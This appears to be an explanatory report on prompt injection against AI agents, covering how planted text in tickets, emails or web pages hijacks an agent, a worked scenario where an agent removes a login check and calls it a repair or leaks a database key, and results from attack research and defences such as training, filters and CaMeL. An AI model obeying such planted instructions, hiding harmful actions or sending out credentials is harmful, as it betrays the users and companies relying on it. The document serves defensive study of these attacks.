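# Securing AI agents against prompt injection: the risk that remains, who is responsible for it, and what people must approve

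## How prompt injection turns an agent against its user

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker writes text that the model reads while doing another job, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. If a chatbot can only answer questions, the attack produces a bad answer, but it is more serious when the model can also act.

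An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a support ticket, sends an email or starts a software release. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the harness and the environment. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and enforces settings. The environment is the product and machine on which the agent runs, with the files and systems it can reach. An open environment gives an attacker more places to plant text, and each added tool increases what a successful attacker can do.

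### One turn of the agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, handles a turn. The user sends a request, and the harness and the provider's server then assemble a prompt, which lists general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment and, at the end, the user's request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output).

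Software then converts the whole list into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces further tokens from that single sequence. These form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as one to read a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model names a tool and supplies the arguments, and the harness executes the call, although Anthropic's own servers do this for some tools, such as web search. The harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, and a single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

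When a tool returns a result, the harness appends it to the model's prompt. If the tool fetched a web page or a ticket, whoever wrote it has written part of that prompt. Anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written or changed is untrusted content. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence from the first tool call is still there at the fiftieth unless the harness has compressed the conversation to save space. In Anthropic's interface, the harness returns tool results inside a message with the user role, in a block marked as a tool result.

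### Labels without a boundary

Providers try to get models to act on the labels. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "Chain of Command", which gives every instruction an authority level. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one with more authority. It should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But whether the model follows this ranking depends on how it processes the sequence, and the ranking includes no mechanism outside the model to enforce it.

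Databases can enforce a boundary between commands and data. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program passes them on for execution. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database engine never interprets the contents as a command. Processors have a similar safeguard, the no-execute bit, which marks regions of memory as data that the processor must not run. Language models have no equivalent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, traces the weakness to the single stream of tokens, in which nothing separates trusted from untrusted text by source. Developers can surround a document with markers or add a written warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*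 (2026) recommends such measures as good engineering but cautions that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

Models rely instead on learned cues, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found a way to measure in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, recorded the model's activations, and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the activations. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in which they had relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If labels governed the model's processing, the classifier should have rated these messages as tool output. But in all four models, it rated them 76 to 88 percent likely to be user text and no more than 20 percent likely to be tool output. Text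 that sounds like a user affects the activations in much the same way as text that carries the user label.

The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command to steal a file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the wording around the command. Across 1,000 single attempts, the attack success rate (the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) was 2 percent in the group where the command registered least strongly as user text and 70 percent in the group where it registered most strongly. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the largest commercial models, which would need to be tested separately.

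An agent should often follow instructions it finds in tool results. It learns how to use a tool from the tool's description, and how to work on a project from the project's files. If a bug report lists the steps to reproduce a crash, a useful agent carries them out. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's task, and attackers write theirs with that judgement in mind.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

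In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model directly. For example, a visitor to a shop's website might get the shop's assistant to ignore or reveal its instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants text in content that the agent will fetch. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in their CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, when researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Some cases fall in between, such as when a user copies a passage from a hostile website and pastes it into the chat.

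Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user is the attacker, trying to get round the model's own safeguards, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Usage still varies. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) reserve "prompt injection" for instructions from a third party whose interests conflict with those of the user or the model's owner. Ye and colleagues also use the term for jailbreaks in which the user's message imitates a more privileged role.

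This distinction matters for securing an agent because a jailbreaker will confirm any action the system asks about, while the victim of an indirect injection wants the attack to fail and can stop it if asked to confirm the action at the right moment. What follows is mainly about indirect injection.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating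 system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but the compiler worked with authority from both the company and the user and had no way to keep the two apart. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone can trick into using its authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves.

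The Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2026 guidance, written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent taking actions it has permission to take, which delays detection.

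Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission, so that a user who names a file for the output must also supply the right to write to it. This works because a programmer can specify, line by line, which permission the compiler uses for which job. A programmer can't specify this inside a language model, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable". He advises designing for the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

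### The ticket agent

Suppose a company sells a web application. Anyone with an account can report a fault by filing a ticket. The company's agent reads each ticket, looks for the fault in the code and drafts a repair.

The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent platform. If two companies supply them, they control different things and need separate names. The software company is the customer because it configured the agent, connected it to its systems and put it to use. Laws often call this party the deployer. The people who file tickets are called "reporters" here, to avoid having two kinds of customer.

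A support engineer assigns tickets to the agent and is its user. A developer reviews each change the agent proposes. A release manager decides on deployments, which put changed code or settings into the live system. The head of security is accountable for the whole arrangement.

| Tool | Access behind it | What a hijacked agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | All tickets and their attachments | Collect other reporters' data |
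| Edit code | A working copy of the company's code | Add a weakness or remove a check |
| Run tests | Commands in a test environment that has network access and holds a database key | Read the key and send it out |
| Propose a change | A token for the service that stores the code | Present a harmful change as a repair |
| Request a deployment | The right to ask for a release, not to start one | Press for the release of a harmful change |

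The database key and the token are credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system, and the system generally cannot verify that the holder is the rightful one.

This set-up probably conflicts with the Australian guidance, which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet products such as Codex are mainly used to write and edit code.

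### From one ticket to a harmful change or a leaked key

Suppose a reporter files a ticket about a login fault and includes repair instructions worded like a note from the company's own developers. The support engineer assigns the ticket, the harness appends its text to the prompt, and the model treats the note as part of its task. The agent edits the login code so that a check no longer runs. The tests still pass because none of them covers that check. The agent then proposes the change, describes it as a repair in the summary, and requests a deployment. If the developer and the release manager both approve, the application will have a security hole that the reporter knows how to find.

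Each step in that sequence can look normal on its own. Kurakin and colleagues cite a starker example from earlier research, in which a ransomware attack is made up of three routine administrative tasks: listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

Leaking a key takes fewer steps, and a reviewer may never see it happen. The planted text leads the agent to read the database key in the test environment and send it to an address the attacker controls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses such a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Text hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out through a network command. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but by mistake it let this one run without approval. Switching off the agent does not help once a key has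 leaked, because the attacker can use the key directly. The company has to cancel the key and give a new one to every system that relied on it.

The blast radius is the most damage a hijacked agent could do with the access it has. For the ticket agent, that is everything in the table's last column plus whatever the stolen credentials open. If the test key also opens the live database, the blast radius includes every record in it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns against keys that never change or that several agents share, and describes a support-ticket agent whose poorly separated environment let an attacker move on to the agents that handled billing and refunds. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, reduces the blast radius. The ticket agent's key would then open only the test database. Egress control is a limit, enforced outside the model,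 on where the agent's environment can send data. If the limit is tight, the agent would have nowhere to send the key even if it could read it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen defences are in place. The ticket agent will have some because reporters can keep filing tickets. A reporter who sees the first attempt fail can reword the second. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one that is revised in response to the defence it meets rather than taken from a fixed list of attack texts. David C, who doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete cure, tells risk owners to manage the risk through design and operation, and adds that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

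People can decide whether to accept some of the remaining risk. An approval gate blocks an action until a named person approves it. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each action to always run, need approval or stay blocked. The gate works when software outside the model enforces it. Bolin describes how the prompt that Codex builds includes instructions on when the model should ask the user for permission, but such instructions are open to the same manipulation as the rest of the prompt. In the ticket agent's case, the deployment system holds the credential that starts a release. An attacker can make the agent request a deployment repeatedly, but nothing goes live until the release manager has approved that particular change.

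## What model training and input filters achieve against attackers who adapt

An approval gate stops a harmful action after the model has chosen it, but two other defences act earlier. Providers train their models to disregard planted instructions, and either the provider or the customer can add a filter to catch planted text before it reaches the model. Both make attacks fail more often, but how much more often depends on the attacker. Until late 2025, most researchers tested these defences with fixed lists of attack texts, which made them look far more effective than they are against an attacker who can try again.

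### Training a model to rank its sources

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model which source to obey when instructions conflict. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2024, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule a precise form. Begin with B₀, the set of all responses the model could produce. Then take the roles in order of priority: system, developer, user, tool. The instructions in role i pick out a set Cᵢ of responses that would satisfy them. If some of the responses still in play are in that set, keep only those. If none are, ignore that role's instructions. In symbols:

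Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this intersection contains at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the software company's developer message forbids the ticket agent to reveal credentials, and a ticket asks it to paste the database key into its reply. No response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the ticket. But if the ticket asks for an extra change to the login code and no other message forbids it, one response can satisfy all the messages. Under the rule as written, the model should then follow the ticket's instruction. The Model Spec's rule on tool output closes this gap in theory, but an agent that works from bug reports still has to judge which of their instructions to follow.

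Guo and colleagues taught the rule through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can reward shortcuts. For example, a model that has to protect a password can score well by refusing every request that mentions one. The researchers therefore mixed in harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. They kept the tasks simple, such as avoiding a banned word or producing a set format, so that a low score would show that the model had followed the wrong source. A short program graded each answer, because a language model used as a grader can be fooled. A second model, without safety restrictions, wrote the conflicting messages. It tested each draft on the current version of the model in training and revised it within a fixed number of tries, so the attacks became harder as the model improved.

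The researchers applied this to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that respected the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. The training tasks were mostly about passwords, banned words and formats, but the gains carried over to agents, and the trained model got the maximum score on an internal set of fixed injections in tool output. Ordinary conversation got slightly worse, with GPT-5-Mini's win rate against the answers of an older model, o1, falling from 71 to 66 percent.

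*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training examples built from two conflicting text-processing instructions. A program carries out each instruction, producing one response that obeys the right source and one that obeys the wrong source, and the model learns to prefer the first.

This kind of training makes a model more likely to follow the ranking, but about 12 percent of the adaptive human attacks on GPT-5-Mini still worked afterwards.

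### Training against an automated attacker

A model that trains on a stored collection of attacks tends to learn the patterns in that collection. A provider can avoid this by training an attacker at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model that OpenAI built for this purpose. Each round of its training has five steps:

1. Software selects a task for a defending agent, a goal for the attacker (such as sending out simulated private data) and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
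2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises.
3. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task.
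5. Both models learn from the outcome.

The defender must finish its task, so it cannot win by refusing to work. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. OpenAI then trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses, and its attacks became more varied. The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series.

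In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in more cases than the human contestants had. OpenAI also tested it on a live agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the live agent. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Someone attacking the ticket agent could likewise build a similar agent on the same commercial model, practise on it in private and file only the ticket that worked.

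OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. For testing, Wallace and colleagues held out the attacks that had worked most often, whole datasets, and all of agentic coding, which is the kind of work the ticket agent does. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50 and 89 percent of the attacks in these held-out sets. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, on average fewer than 4 percent of attempts succeeded. After correcting a grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the stored human attacks from the competition.

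These figures differ mainly because the tests used different attacks. The reserved sets contained attacks that had already proved effective, while the human attacks came from a contest against earlier models. Most of the difficult tests used GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training material, so they provide less evidence about attackers who take other approaches. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses, and they call robustness "far from solved".

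Google has also trained its Gemini models to resist prompt injection. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this training lowered attack success without significantly harming normal performance, but that "no model is completely immune". It said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### Screening incoming text

An input classifier is a filter, usually a separate and smaller model, that labels incoming text safe or unsafe. If it labels a ticket unsafe, the harness can withhold the ticket, remove the suspicious part or alert someone. The customer can add a filter without changing the main model. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), three common filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Their developers trained them on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks.

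Because a filter learns from examples, it lets some attacks through and blocks some harmless text. Making it stricter stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. This trade-off is awkward for the ticket agent because an attack can look much like the rest of a bug report, which is full of commands to run and settings to change.

David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* presents the company's classifiers as one of several layers, alongside measures such as removing suspicious links and asking the user for confirmation. These layers are added to a model that has already had adversarial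 training. It is reasonable to expect a filter to catch attacks copied from elsewhere.

### Twelve defences under sustained attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published the results of attacks on 12 defences. The developers of most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. Some methods were automated searches that kept improving on the most promising attempts, and others trained an attacker model. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They did not hold the automated attackers to a small budget because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so their success rates are for many attempts at each target.

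Some of the defences relied only on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with the adaptive search. Attacks succeeded 71 percent of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant filter, and more than 90 percent of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

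The last group of defences relied on a secret. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a hidden request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text rather than the user. The search succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

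These results seriously undermine the original evaluations, but they don't transfer directly to every trained model. The trained defences in the study had learned from attacks that were fixed in advance or fairly weak. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when researchers searched for new attacks during training. *IH-Challenge* and GPT-Red both do this, and Nasr worked on both. The 96 percent figure for MetaSecAlign is therefore poor evidence about GPT-5.6.

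The filter results also assumed a well-informed attacker. After each attempt, the automated search received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which a reporter filing tickets would not normally see. But people often did better than the software. In a subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues compared them, the human participants together succeeded every time and the automated search 69 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that failing to break a defence, even after trying hard, never proves that it is robust.

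### A crowd against 13 models

Gray Swan AI, a security company, worked with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States to run the competition whose scenarios OpenAI reused. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it.

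All 13 models failed at least some of the time. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rate includes all the failed drafts that came before a success, so it can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Contestants eventually broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace as attempts increased, which suggests that the contestants were not running out of ideas.

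Attacks succeeded least often in coding scenarios, at 2.5 percent of attempts, compared with 4.8 percent for other tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because their coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, resembled the models' safety training. That would benefit the ticket agent, but they did not test the explanation.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. One family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Running an unusual model therefore gives a customer little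 protection, since an attacker who develops an attack on a strong model can often reuse it on a weaker one.

Across all the models, general ability correlated only weakly with robustness, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than general ability.

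Contestants had more help than most real attackers. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have weakened them; Kimi K2 resisted more of the replayed attacks with reasoning on. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack could achieve. That is reasonable given how much the contestants knew, but it doesn't allow for more skilled attackers. GPT-Red later did better than the contestants in the same scenarios against GPT-5.1.

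### Filters against an attacker with little information

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested defences against a weaker attacker than one with confidence scores and ample computing power. Their automated attacker did not know which defence the agent was using or exactly what the user had asked for. It learned only how often each attempt succeeded, which a thief who plants false payment details could learn by counting the payments that arrive. They gave it six rounds to improve each attack, ran it against ten defences and five models, and compared the results with those of a standard fixed attack.

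PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack, but with GPT-4o-mini behind it, the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0 percent of cases, compared with 52.4 percent without any defence. The filter therefore prevented almost half of the successes, though someone who had seen only the fixed-attack results would have expected it to prevent them all. The result also depends heavily on the model that reads what the filter lets through. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded in only 4.6 percent of cases.

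A weak test can also overstate how well a filter works, because the model may resist the attack without it. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 percent of cases with no defence, so even a filter that did nothing would appear to work almost perfectly against that attack on that model.

Filters also make the agent less useful. On every model, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless content that the agents needed. At the software company, the agent would fail to resolve some tickets, which would give support engineers a reason to switch the filter off.

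Attacks succeeded most often when the user left the choice of action to outside content. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user had specified. A request to change an address to a stated new address leaves nothing open, whereas a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves the actions to whoever can edit the list. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3 percent of cases when the user had specified everything and in 54.2 percent when the user had left the action open. In the open cases, an attacker can present a harmful step as ordinary data that doesn't read like a command. Limits on the agent's actions that were enforced outside the model worked better on these tasks.

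The ticket agent's task is fairly open-ended, because "Fix whatever this ticket describes" lets whoever filed the ticket choose what the agent does. A support engineer could instead name the fault and the part of the code that the agent may change. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives similar advice to users of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, and adds that specific instructions make attacks harder but don't remove the risk.

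### Up to 320 attempts by a swarm of agents

By late 2026 the most robust models resisted nearly all the attacks left over from the Gray Swan competition. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. They built 100 new scenarios in which an agent works on a user's request with a set of tools, and an attacker controls part of the last tool result. The attacker tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool with exactly the right details. In one scenario, the user was booking a tutoring session and the attacker wanted the agent to record a set of health measurements.

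Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario in eight teams of two. They could see one another's best attempts and leave notes. Each agent could test up to 20 attempts on the target, or 320 across the group. The strongest attacker, running on Gemini 4 Argon, produced these results.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
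| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was much more robust than the other models. Yet it failed in 13 scenarios within the first 150 attempts and in another 21 by the end, so its failures were not tailing off. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the attacker. When three weaker Gemini models took turns as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all their attacks in the main comparison at 150 attempts. In a separate comparison, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 broke it in about 3 percent of scenarios. An unchanged model can therefore become less robust as better attackers become available.

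Kurakin and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker harmless goals. A model that would otherwise follow a planted instruction may refuse to send out a password because the request looks like theft. Harmless goals remove that second defence, so the tests show how well the model resists the instruction itself. The success rates are probably higher than they would be for openly damaging actions, but they are still relevant to the ticket agent, for which a damaging change can look like routine maintenance.

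Other conditions favoured the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google normally places around its Gemini models, as well as the safety classifiers that might have stopped Gemini from helping with an attack. After each attempt, the attacking agents received a score showing how close they had come. A reporter would not get such precise feedback from the ticket agent, and would have to file hundreds of tickets unless they practised elsewhere. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker who is still refining an attack may leave traces.

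The same paper includes a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences in place. The attacker ran on GLM-5.3, and the scenarios came from an older public collection. The attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an existing open-source attack tool succeeded in 2 of 80. Attacks could therefore still get through with the defences on. The defences can't be credited with the whole difference from the main results, because the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts also changed.

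### The argument from SQL injection

Every model in these studies failed somewhere, but this alone does not show that all future models will. David C's December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre gives a reason to expect it, which rests on how language models work. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. SQL injection, like several other old security flaws, happens when a system treats data as instructions.
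2. SQL injection has a complete fix, parameterised queries, because a database engine handles instructions and data differently.
3. A language model, which only predicts the next token, makes no such difference.
4. Filters, training and markers try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.

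The history in the first two premises is accurate, although the fix for SQL injection was slow to take effect. David C notes that attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the flaw became known, and became rare only once developers had better default tools. The third premise is accurate for current models. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that training gives a model some ability to distinguish where text comes from, but that an attacker can imitate the cues it uses. The argument might not apply to a future model that processed trusted and untrusted text through separate channels, and David C limits his claim to current models.

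The fourth premise describes the defences fairly, but it doesn't establish how well they work. A learned distinction could be poor or extremely good. The argument rules out a guarantee that no text an attacker writes can ever act as an instruction, but it doesn't show that the share of successful attacks must stay above any particular level. Most of David C's wording is consistent with this. He writes that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated and that there is "a good chance" it never will be in the way SQL injection has been. He is firmer when he tells the people who own the risk that no product can remove it entirely. That is sensible advice for anyone choosing a product today, but the premises alone don't establish that it will always be true.

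A system can also be secure without an absolute barrier. Nasr and colleagues observe that many real systems are safe because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. They contrast such systems with a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day. A language model could in principle become so hard to attack that the lack of an absolute barrier would hardly matter. The dispute is over whether a determined attacker will always be able to find a working attack without spending more effort than it is worth.

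The evidence so far is mixed on whether training can make up for the missing boundary. Robustness has risen quickly. Under the same attack, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1 percent of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 66 percent. But Gemini 4 Argon still failed in a third of the scenarios, and 320 attempts is a tiny amount of effort by the standards of cryptography. Stronger evidence would be a model that resists far more attempts, including from attackers as capable as itself.

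### Near-saturation and "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"

Two weeks after David C's post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had just updated Atlas because its own automated attacker had found a new class of attack. In its published example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and instead sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI called deterministic guarantees against this kind of attack "challenging" but said it was optimistic about reducing the risk in practice.

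Less than a year later, human testing results looked much more encouraging. Kurakin and colleagues report that replayed attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They describe human testing as close to saturation, meaning it no longer exposes enough failures to tell good models apart. GPT-5.6's perfect result on the stored attacks fits this pattern.

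The newer figures measure how well models resist replayed attacks that people wrote for the models of late 2025, so they don't refute OpenAI's forecast. The failure of those attacks is good evidence that copying old attacks no longer works well against the best models, and that an attacker now needs more skill or better software. It doesn't show much about how well a new model resists attacks developed against it. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 34 of 100 scenarios when tested with a search for such attacks, although the goals were harmless and the model ran without its usual outside defences.

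OpenAI's statement is a forecast from a company with unusually good access to its own failures, and it supports planning for some attacks to succeed. It gives no success rate, so customers can't use it to judge whether the remaining risk is large or small, and it could still be true if the rate kept falling. OpenAI responded by continuing to find attacks and train against them. Google describes a similar continuous search for new attacks on its Workspace products, using its own testers and outside programmes.

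It would be useful for the software company to ask a provider whether the attackers in its tests could revise their attacks against the model on sale, and how many times. The company cannot learn this from an attack success rate below 1 percent on replayed attacks.

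## What limits enforced by code achieve, and what they leave open

A customer can also plan for the model to fail. Ordinary software around the model can limit its actions, so that an attacker who fools the model still can't make it send out a file or start a payment. These limits are deterministic, meaning the same request always gets the same answer, however the attacker words the planted text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends limits that nothing in the prompt can override, because detection alone is too unreliable.

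### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, a design with two models. A privileged model can use tools but sees only the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. The privileged model refers to that content by a name, such as "email summary 1", and can pass it to a tool without reading it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) points out a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can alter the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the user's plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

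Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
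2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. To get the address, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which reads the email and must return text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so its tags record that.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In this example, the agent may always fetch email, but it may send email only to a trusted address. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

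A planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox has no effect here, because the program is already written and contains no such step. A planted address enters the program, but the check in step 5 catches it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

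The CaMeL paper states that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users asked for confirmation too often may start approving everything.

The ticket agent would fit this design badly. The privileged model would receive the support engineer's request to fix the fault described in a ticket, but not the ticket itself, so it could not plan the repair. The quarantined model could draft the repair, but then the whole change would carry the ticket's tags. CaMeL could still ensure that the change went only to the company's code service, but it could not establish that the change was a good one.

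### FIDES: labels that follow the data

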